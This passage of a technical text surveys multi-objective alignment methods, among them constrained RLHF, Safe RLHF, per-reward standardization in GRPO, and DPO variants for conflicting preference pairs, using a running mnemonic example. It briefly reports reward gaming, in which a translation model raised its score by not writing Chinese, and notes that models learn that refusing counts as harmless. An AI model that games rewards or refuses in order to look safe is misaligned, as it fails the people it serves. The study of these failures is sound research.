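Minimum standards are attractive because a teacher may find it easier to say how vivid a mnemonic must be than to say what vividness is worth in units of simplicity. In constrained training, the developer maximizes the average reward on one dimension while keeping the average on another above a threshold. For the mnemonics, she might maximize average simplicity subject to an average imageability of at least 0.5. The standard method builds a function called the Lagrangian:

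$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\text{simplicity}] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{imageability}] - 0.5\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short of the minimum. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current value of $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$. The update raises $\lambda$ if average imageability is below 0.5 and lowers it if the average is above 0.5.

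For any fixed $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum again. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.71, A is the best mnemonic, so the policy misses the threshold and $\lambda$ rises. If $\lambda$ is above 0.71, B is the best, so the policy exceeds the threshold and $\lambda$ falls. The solution is a policy that writes A 57% of the time and B 43%, with an average simplicity of 0.69. The weight on simplicity is then 1 / (1 + 0.71), or 0.58, which is where A and B tie. A constraint on averages is therefore a way of finding the weights, and it doesn't give C a better chance.

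The example also shows why this kind of training can be unstable, because a tiny change in $\lambda$ switches the best output from A to B. A drift penalty makes the switch gradual. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) says that methods based on Lagrangians or penalties often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly, and proposes a different algorithm for maximizing one objective while keeping others above thresholds.

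### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters ranked replies to the same prompt separately on each. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when raters gave a single overall preference.

A threshold needs a score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked raters to label each reply as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They trained a cost model on the comparisons and labels together, so that harmful replies tend to have costs above zero and safe replies costs below zero. The policy then maximized

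$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d\big)$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the cost, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above $-d$ and falls when it is below.

The researchers ran three rounds of data collection and training on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. On their test prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the multiplier, because from the second round the team also added prompts that had provoked harmful replies.

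A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues multiplied the cost by a fixed weight and subtracted it from the reward, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one dimension at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would have the same best policy. The advantage must therefore come from adjusting the weight as the policy changes, from reaching a good weight that the seven missed, or from chance.

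### Averages that hide bad outputs

A constraint on the average cost lets safe replies offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second reply is unsafe. The mixed policy for mnemonics has the same defect. It meets its imageability threshold on average, but 57% of its output is A, which scores 0.2.

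To fix this, they replace each cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$, so that harmful replies count in full and very safe ones can't offset them. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, while training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe replies.

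The same change makes C reachable. If the penalty counts only shortfalls below an imageability of 0.5, A's score becomes $0.9 - 0.3\lambda$, while B stays at 0.4 and C at 0.6. C wins once $\lambda$ is above 1. But the average shortfall can never be negative, so a multiplier updated by the usual rule can only rise. The developer would then have to cap the multiplier or accept an increasingly cautious policy.

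A limit on the failure rate avoids this. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) scores each constraint as either broken or kept and sets a maximum rate for breaking it. In a small simulated world, for example, an agent was allowed to step on lava or run its battery low in 1% of cases. If a developer allowed 10% of mnemonics to fall below 0.5 for imageability, the policy that scored highest on simplicity within the limit would write A 10% of the time and C 90%. This limit is also easy to explain to a teacher.

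None of these methods guarantees that a trained model will meet its constraint on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for this and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. Other successors simplify training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

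### From target levels to weights

A developer can set a target for every dimension and let the mathematics supply all the weights. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, look for the policy closest to the starting model whose average reward on each dimension $k$ is at least a target $c_k$. They call the list of targets a value palette. The solution has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_K r_K(x,y)}$$

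The developer finds the multipliers by maximizing

$$g(\lambda) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda_1 r_1 + \dots + \lambda_K r_K}\big] + \lambda_1 c_1 + \dots + \lambda_K c_K, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is over outputs of the starting model, so this step needs only a sample of scored outputs (2,000 in the experiments) and no training. The function has a single peak when the targets are achievable, so if the search never converges, the targets are not achievable.

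A starting model that writes A, B and C equally often has average scores of 0.63 for simplicity and 0.53 for imageability. With targets of 0.64 and 0.54, the multipliers are 8.1 and 5.8, and the policy writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The multipliers determine both the weights and $\beta$, which a developer otherwise chooses separately. Their ratio is equivalent to weights of 0.58 and 0.42, and their sum, 13.9, is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1 / 13.9, or 0.072. Targets of 0.7 on both dimensions are impossible to meet, because a policy with an average simplicity of 0.7 can have an average imageability of at most 0.48.

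Wang and colleagues also prove that weighted sums of rewards can reach every point on the Pareto front of average levels. C is not on that front, so the result is consistent with the failure to reach it.

In their experiments, they set targets as percentiles of the starting model's own scores. For a small model, OPT-1.3B, they aimed to raise average humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to the 70th percentile while keeping coherence and two other qualities at their original levels. They applied the multipliers either by generating 16 replies to each prompt and picking one with probability proportional to the exponential in the formula, or by fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning.

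| Version of OPT-1.3B | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Choosing among 16 replies | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Choosing among replies improved all three target qualities, but the fine-tuned model was less helpful and much less coherent than the original. The targets were achievable according to the method's calculation, but that calculation is for an ideal policy, and a short training run on a small model may not come close to it. The 80th percentile was achievable for Llama2-7B-chat but not for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

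The targets still helped to avoid bad weights. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with random achievable targets, 52% of the models improved on the original in both helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 35% when they used random weights. A developer who chose weights with some care might do better than either random method.

### Scale and spread

A weighted sum of rewards gives more influence to the dimension with the larger spread, which is also a problem when summing raters' scores. If all the mnemonics for a word score between 0.50 and 0.52 for imageability, their order will depend almost entirely on simplicity.

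GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning described earlier, makes this easy to overlook. In its usual form, it adds up the rewards and standardizes the total within each group of outputs for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

The result $A_i$, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of output $i$. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the total on a standard scale but doesn't change how much each reward contributes to it relative to the others.

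*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns little from the first reward.

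The researchers saw the practical effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese. One reward measured translation quality and the other measured readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to score well by not writing Chinese. The share of output in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When the researchers standardized each reward separately before adding them, the share fell to 5.6%.

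A reward function that heavily penalized text that wasn't Chinese worked even better. The share was 1.2% under ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with separate standardization. In a test on translation into Japanese, estimating each reward's average and spread once, before training, also prevented the problem. Putting the rewards on sensible scales therefore seems to matter more than standardizing them within every group.

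### Standardizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives a second reason to standardize rewards separately. Suppose a model writes two mnemonics for a word, and each can pass or fail on simplicity and on imageability. If the first fails both tests and the second passes one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 either way, because dividing by the standard deviation of the totals removes the difference between the cases. GDPO standardizes each reward before adding them, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. It then standardizes the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates.

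Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on using software tools, with rewards for correctness and format, and on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The mathematics results below are for AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
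| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Before this training, the smaller mathematics model got 29.8% right but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lost nearly 7 points. On easier mathematics tests, the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation failed in the tool task, where the resulting model produced the correct format 0% of the time.

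In a later comparison, *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits from GDPO. They trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards, including whether the program ran, whether it passed every test and how fast it was. GDPO's average pass rate over four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their method did better than both at every size. It keeps the weighted total and changes only the number it is divided by, so that one reward with a large spread can't determine the size of the update. In their worked example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance GRPO uses in its division.

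Standardizing each reward separately also changes which outputs training favours. If a model writes A, B and C for one word, equal weights give totals of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.1, so GRPO raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C equally. The three imageability scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and the simplicity scores 0.25. Dividing each score by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.58 for simplicity and 0.42 for imageability. The advantages become 0.11 for A, 0.12 for B and −0.23 for C, so training now favours A and B almost equally and lowers the probability of C.

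*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing rewards before standardizing them makes outputs with equal totals, such as A and C, indistinguishable. It treats this as lost information, but if the weights reflect what the developer wants, A and C are equally good and GRPO should treat them alike. Standardizing each reward separately is an improvement when the weights are guesses and the scales are accidental, but it overrides deliberate weights and scales, and does so differently for each word.

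Standardizing can also amplify noise. If all the mnemonics for a word are about equally simple, the small differences in their simplicity scores may be reward model errors. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes those errors as large as real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lower bound on the noise in an update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Standardizing each dimension separately makes it more likely that at least one will have a very small standard deviation.

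The argument for separate standardization is strongest in constrained training. Girgis and colleagues show that if GRPO standardizes the combined total, each constraint's effective weight is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the total's standard deviation. Raising one multiplier changes the total's standard deviation and therefore all the other weights, so the algorithm can't reliably enforce one constraint without disturbing the rest. Standardizing each part before adding them up removes this side effect. The algorithm then no longer optimizes the original Lagrangian exactly, but in their gridworld, driving and mathematics experiments the policies kept to the constraints better.

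### Easy rewards and hard ones

Weights can fail to set priorities even when rewards are on the same scale, because some rewards are easier to earn. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a model could meet the length limit by writing less, and both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while accuracy fell. The researchers then reduced the weight on length to prioritize accuracy. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

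Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO got 57.7% of the AIME questions right, compared with 53.1% without that condition. It exceeded the length limit in 12.3% of answers, which was more than the 0.2% without the condition but far less than the 85.6% before training. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects under the conditional reward.

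A mnemonic developer could use the same device by counting imageability only when simplicity is at least 0.5. B would then get no points for its vivid scene and would score 0.4, while A and C would tie at 1.1. Developers can also change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) does this because rewards level off at different times. In its tool-use experiment, correctness stopped improving early while format was still changing.

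### Estimating weights from overall scores

Developers often set weights by hand, train a model, then adjust the weights based on the results and train again. Equal weights are a common default, but Ichihara and colleagues warn against them when one dimension matters more than another (safety more than style, for example) or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

A developer can instead estimate weights from people who score each dimension and also give an overall score. The simplest method is linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall scores. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) prove that this can fail badly when evaluators don't simply add up the qualities. For some sensible ways of judging, in which a better score on one dimension never lowers the overall score, the error of the best linear fit is of the same order as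 that of random guessing. With unbalanced data, regression can also rank the dimensions' importance incorrectly.

The three mnemonics provide an extreme example. Suppose a student's overall score for a mnemonic is the lower of its simplicity and imageability scores, which gives 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. The linear formula that fits these exactly is 2.75 − 2.5 × simplicity − 1.5 × imageability. Both weights are negative, as if she disliked the two qualities she insists on. Fitting the formula to more varied mnemonics would make the weights positive, but no weighted sum would reproduce her rule.

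Kitch and Shah cite an interview study about allocating kidneys in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Their own method assumes only that the overall score never falls when a dimension's score rises. It penalizes departures from a weighted sum and sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data, so it stays close to a weighted sum when a weighted sum fits well.

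Tripadvisor hotel reviews rate the whole stay as well as aspects such as cleanliness and location. On these reviews, the method predicted overall ratings better than regression did. It reduced the error that a better model could remove by up to 69%, but the predictions improved only modestly because most of the remaining error was noise in the ratings. The 69% figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know what evaluators value.

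Kitch and Shah also analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score, though the other two also counted. Using a simplified model of the process, the researchers estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers turned these ratings into overall scores in the same way.

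Evaluators therefore differ in how they combine dimensions as well as in how they score them, and a formula fitted to the whole group does not match how some of them judge. The weights also depend on what the overall score measures. If the score comes from students' ratings, the weights reflect what students like in a mnemonic. To learn how much simplicity and imageability help students remember, a developer would have to fit the weights to measured results instead.

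## Learning from preference pairs that contradict each other

DPO needs no reward models, but each pair it learns from must have a single winner. A developer who collects separate votes on simplicity and imageability will often get a different winner on each. In the earlier table of invented scores, mnemonic A wins on simplicity (0.9 to 0.4) and mnemonic B wins on imageability (0.9 to 0.2). SMART's developers merged conflicting votes, ratings and attempts into one label. They had no labels for simplicity or imageability, so the mnemonic examples below are hypothetical.

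### What opposite labels do

Let $s$ be the quantity inside the DPO loss, which measures how far the policy has moved towards A and away from B:

$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

A label that says A wins adds $-\log \sigma(s)$ to the loss, and a label that says B wins adds $-\log \sigma(-s)$. If a share $p$ of the labels favours A, the average loss and its slope are

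$$L(s) = -p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-s), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = \sigma(s) - p$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(s) = p$. With equal numbers of both labels, $p$ is 0.5 and the best $s$ is zero, so DPO keeps the starting model's odds between A and B.

Opposite labels still affect training, because they resist any movement away from those odds. If other pairs have pushed $s$ up to 1, the label for A pushes it further up with a strength of 0.27, and the label for B pushes it back down with a strength of 0.73. The slopes of the two losses cancel exactly only when $s$ is zero. The losses themselves are both positive, so they cannot sum to zero, although Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe them as opposites that do in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*.

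### The data mix as a hidden weight

Unequal numbers of labels can produce a preference that nobody intended. If a dataset has 3,000 simplicity labels and 1,000 imageability labels, and most pairs look like A and B, then about three quarters of the labels favour the simpler mnemonic. The best $s$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of A against B would rise by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Even a 60 to 40 split would raise them 58-fold. A short training run will also raise the odds, though perhaps not by as much.

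The developer could multiply each simplicity loss by $w$ and each imageability loss by $1-w$, but if she pools the pairs, the number of pairs for each dimension would still affect its influence. In this dataset, she would have to weight each imageability label three times as heavily as each simplicity label to give the two dimensions equal influence. Averaging the loss within each dimension and then adding the two averages has the same effect.

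Pooling the labels also implicitly gives more weight to the preference that raters label more consistently. For example, if there are equal numbers of simplicity and imageability labels, and 95% of the simplicity labels favour A while only 60% of the imageability labels favour B, then 67.5% of all labels favour A. Raters probably agree more readily on whether a keyword is simple than on whether a scene is vivid, so pooling would tend to favour simplicity.

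Pooling labels across dimensions also understates large differences, just as pooling votes across raters understates strong preferences. A may be much simpler than B, while B is only slightly more vivid than A, but the two labels count equally.

### How common conflicts are

Li and colleagues counted conflicts in BeaverTails, a dataset of replies to safety-related questions, and in HelpSteer, whose raters scored up to five qualities of each reply. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted them in 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, treating the shorter summary in each pair as the preferred one for conciseness.

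| Data | Dimensions | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Three | 11.9% |
| HelpSteer | Five | 17.9% |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 53.8% |
| Reddit summaries | Quality, conciseness | 60% |

Li and colleagues measured the harm by training models on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict gave worse results on both dimensions, for two training methods and both datasets. With one of the methods, models trained on 90% conflicting pairs were hardly better than before training. But when few pairs conflicted, changing the relative weights of the dimensions altered the models' behaviour less, so a developer had a narrower choice of trade-offs.

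### Dropping the conflicting pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs in which one output is at least as good as the other on every dimension. *VC-Soup* (2026) does this with a consistency score. It puts the reward gaps between the two outputs on a common scale, then scores each pair near 1 if the preferred output is better on every dimension and below 0 if it is better on one dimension but worse on another.

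A small, clean dataset can be enough to improve a model. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only examples on which several automatic evaluators agreed. Training on these 1,871 examples improved Mistral-7B on several tests of general instruction-following, though results for a Llama model were mixed. The evaluators judged general quality, so their disagreements were not necessarily conflicts between dimensions.

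Keeping only the pairs on which every dimension agrees may leave very little data when there are many dimensions. If the dimensions were unrelated, two would agree on half of all pairs, five on one in 16, and fifteen on one in 16,384. *STAGE* (2026) tried this strict filter on 15 dimensions, sampling 16 replies to each of 20,000 prompts. The filter left fewer than 2,000 training examples, so *STAGE* dropped it and paired replies from different models instead.

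Filtering also removes the pairs that show how to make a trade-off. Two Pareto-optimal outputs with different scores always conflict, since otherwise one would be better than the other. Of the six possible pairs among A, B, C (0.6 and 0.5) and the weaker fourth mnemonic (0.5 and 0.4), the filter keeps only the pair of C and the fourth. The model would learn to prefer C to the fourth mnemonic, but nothing about A or B.

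Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, tested this on a toy problem with a known Pareto front. Each output was a number $y$ between 0 and 1. In one version, the first reward was highest at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$, so the front ran from 0 to 0.25 and the rewards conflicted for every pair within it. DPO missed much of the front when trained only on pairs whose two labels agreed. It also missed much of the front when trained on labels from a weighted sum of the rewards, although a single set of weights targets only one point on the front anyway.

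*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against dropping conflicting pairs from language-model training. Its method has a budget of 1,800 labels and chooses which pair to label and on which dimension. It favours labels that are likely to contradict the policy's current preference and push the policy in a new direction. A version that could not choose conflicting pairs had a lower average reward with the same budget in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

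Their explanation is that a policy cannot match two conflicting labels. If one dimension favours A with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, at least one of them must differ from the policy's own probability by 0.4 or more, so at least one label will always change the policy. The change may not be an improvement, and training on both labels could cancel it out.

This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding, but the two studies trained their models differently. Vu and colleagues collected labels one at a time, so a conflicting pair could enter the data with only one of its labels. They also used a method for combining conflicting updates, described below. Conflicting pairs may therefore be useful when a developer selects them carefully, but harmful when she simply adds up their losses. Reward models scored the results in both studies, and in Vu and colleagues' experiments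 the same models had also supplied the labels.

### Choosing one weighted winner

A developer can keep the conflicting pairs by scoring both outputs on every dimension and relabelling each pair to prefer the output with the higher weighted total. For example, if simplicity has a weight of 0.6, output A might total 0.62 and output B 0.60, so A becomes the preferred output. Each pair then has one label, and the developer sets the weights explicitly instead of leaving them to the data mix.

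Like SMART's merged labels, the new label doesn't show how close the decision was. B would win if the weight on simplicity fell to 0.57. With no opposing label, the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows, so nothing in the loss stops DPO at a slight preference. Leaving out pairs with nearly equal totals, as the mathematics tutor's developers did with their merged scores, would reduce this problem but discard some data. Relabelling also needs scores, so the developer must either train reward models or ask raters to score every output.

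### Keeping a separate loss for each dimension

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps the winner on each dimension. The policy writes two new outputs for a prompt, and a separate reward model for each dimension picks a winner. Training then minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses. If A is simpler, B is more vivid, and the weights are 0.7 for simplicity and 0.3 for imageability, the best policy has $\sigma(s) = 0.7$, a moderate preference for A. That preference is the same whether B is far more vivid or only slightly more vivid.

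*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) instead tells the model during training how a response compares on each preference, such as "wins on simplicity, loses on imageability". A conflicting pair then no longer pushes the model in opposite directions under the same conditions. The outcomes come from reward models, whose accuracy limits the result.

Chen and colleagues change how training combines the losses. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in the model's parameters that changes the loss fastest. A weighted sum of gradients can favour one dimension so strongly that the other gets worse. They therefore search near the weighted sum for an update that gives more improvement on the dimension making the least progress. They also cap each dimension's share of this correction at its weight, so that a dimension with a weight of 0.2 cannot dominate the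 correction.

On the Reddit summaries with unequal weights, two methods that only weighted the losses mostly improved the dimension with more weight and worsened the other. The corrected method improved both. Chen and colleagues measured this by how strongly the model preferred the winning summary on each dimension, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a conflicting pair, the two measures add up to 1, so no method can improve both. The joint gains must have come from the 40% of pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one. Their convergence proof shows that the method settles at points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. The method therefore improves the course of training but doesn't resolve the conflict in an individual pair.

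### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, found a way to include several dimensions in DPO with only one label per pair. Their method, multi-objective DPO or MODPO, uses votes on one dimension $k$ and reward models for all the others. It starts from the relation between a reward and its best policy that underlies DPO, but applies it to the weighted total:

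$$w_k r_k(x,y) + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j r_j(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving this for $r_k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{j \ne k} w_j r_j(x,y)\right)$$

The votes on dimension $k$ depend only on differences in $r_k$, so $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the preferred output $y_w$ minus that of the rejected output $y_l$. The loss is then

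$$L_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j \ne k} w_j \big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

The last term is the weighted reward margin of the other dimensions, which is positive if the preferred output is also better on them. Subtracting the margin strengthens the push towards that output when it is better on those dimensions and weakens the push when it is worse.

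Suppose students vote on imageability and a reward model scores simplicity, with equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$. If B wins a vote against A but scores 0.5 lower on simplicity, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.2\Delta + 0.5)$. Before training, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.47, compared with 0.69 in ordinary DPO. The push towards B is also weaker, 0.38 instead of 0.5 (before multiplying by the factor in front of $\Delta$).

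If the imageability rewards are 0.9 for B and 0.2 for A, the gap is 0.7 and B should get 67% of many such votes. The best policy satisfies $0.2\Delta + 0.5 = 0.7$, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the odds of B against A rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Maximizing the weighted rewards gave the same result earlier. If the weight on simplicity rises to 0.7, the same votes give a $\Delta$ of −1.4, so the policy moves towards A even though B won most of the votes in the training data.

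The calculation depends on the simplicity model having the right scale. If it scored the mnemonics 9 and 4 instead of 0.9 and 0.4, $\Delta$ would be −21.5 with equal weights, and the policy would almost never write B. Errors in the model's scores affect the policy in the same way. If a pair has only one vote, its loss has no minimum, so the result depends on the policy generalizing from similar pairs.

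Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness and on long answers to factual questions. Training each model took 4.0 GPU hours on the first task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, and 9.4 on the second, compared with 34.0. On the first task, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall as those from reinforcement learning. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn that refusing is harmless. MODPO also beat a plain weighted sum of DPO losses. All the evaluations were automatic, and each set of weights needed its own training run.

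MODPO is less sensitive to the data mix than pooled DPO, but it was still one of the two methods that got worse in Li and colleagues' experiment as the share of conflicting pairs rose.

### Floors instead of weights

Agnihotri's thesis describes MOPO, an algorithm that maximizes one dimension while keeping the others above minimum levels, or floors. It works with votes and needs no reward models. Let $p(y)$ be the chance that output $y$ beats a comparison output on the main dimension, and let $q_k(y)$ be the same chance on each other dimension $k$. MOPO looks for the policy that maximizes

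$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y)\big] \ge b_k \text{ for every } k$$

where $b_k$ is the floor and $\tau$ sets the penalty for drifting. The solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on how often each output wins:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

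Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises when the policy falls below the corresponding floor, as in other constrained training. MOPO then trains the policy to imitate outputs in the dataset, giving more weight to outputs with a larger factor.

Using win rates changes the trade-off between the three mnemonics. Suppose the comparison output is A, B or C with equal probability, and a tie counts as half a win. A then wins 83% of comparisons on simplicity and 17% on imageability, B wins 17% and 83%, and C wins 50% on both. If simplicity is the main dimension and the imageability win rate must be at least 60%, a policy that started with equal shares would write B about half the time, C 31% and A 19%. C keeps nearly all of its original one-third share because win rates don't measure how far A leads on simplicity or B on imageability.

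The win rates for simplicity and imageability add up to 100% for each of these mnemonics, so no policy can reach 60% on both. A developer who set a floor of 60% for each while maximizing a third quality would have to lower at least one floor.

MOPO largely avoids this by setting its own floors. Suitable values are usually unknown, so it regularly resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This makes the floors easier to meet, but they are no longer the developer's minimum standards. If the fraction were 0.9 and the policy fell to its floor every time, five resets would lower the floor by 41%.

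A policy can also meet a minimum win rate on the training data but miss it in use, because win rates are estimated from a limited number of votes. MOPO therefore reweights the data to get a pessimistic estimate of the policy's win rate, and requires that estimate to meet the minimum. The thesis reports that MOPO performed better than the alternatives, or nearly as well as them, in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

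### Writing a better output

Li and colleagues try to replace a conflicting pair with pairs that don't conflict. If mnemonic A is simpler and mnemonic B is more vivid, they look for a new one that is simpler than A and more vivid than B. They can then train the model to prefer the new mnemonic to both. They call such outputs Pareto-optimal, but their requirement is stricter, since a new mnemonic could be Pareto-optimal among the three without being both simpler than A and more vivid than B.

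SIPO first trains one model per dimension with DPO. It mixes the models' predictions to write new outputs, then has the models criticize and revise them. It keeps a new output only if the trained models rate it above both outputs in the original pair on every dimension and on several weighted mixtures of dimensions. A second round of DPO trains each model to prefer the new output to the original two.

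On BeaverTails, SIPO raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 points and the harmlessness reward by 3.0. On HelpSteer, it produced better trade-offs between correctness and verbosity than the alternatives. The filter mattered most, since without it SIPO sometimes did worse on HelpSteer than mixing the first-round models' predictions.

The new outputs did not always improve on the originals in both dimensions. Separate reward models scored them higher on both in HelpSteer. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless but scored about 0.4 points lower for helpfulness than the replies that had won on helpfulness. SIPO filters outputs using the same models it is meant to improve, so those models' errors can let unsuitable outputs through. Li and colleagues found no improvement when they applied the method to pairs without conflicts.

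SIPO works only when the model can write something better than both originals. For A and B, it must write a mnemonic that scores above 0.9 on both simplicity and imageability. Such a mnemonic may exist for "benevolent", but some words have few similar-sounding simple words. If the only simple keyword suggests no vivid scene, no new output can remove the conflict.

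## One model for many trade-offs

MODPO and reinforcement learning on a weighted sum both produce a separate model for each weight vector. But one learner may want simple keywords and another vivid scenes, and either may want a different balance for a word she keeps forgetting. An app with a slider from imageability to simplicity, moving in steps of 10%, would need 11 models. Training 11 such models for helpfulness and harmlessness took Lee and colleagues 102 GPU-hours.

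*MINT* (2026) avoids weights by selecting preference pairs according to whichever dimension scores lowest, but this produces a single model whose balance can't be adjusted. Developers can offer a choice of trade-offs by averaging the parameters of several models, mixing the models' predictions as they generate text, or training one model to follow weights stated in its prompt. SMART offers no choice because its developers trained it on one merged score.

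### Scoring a range of trade-offs

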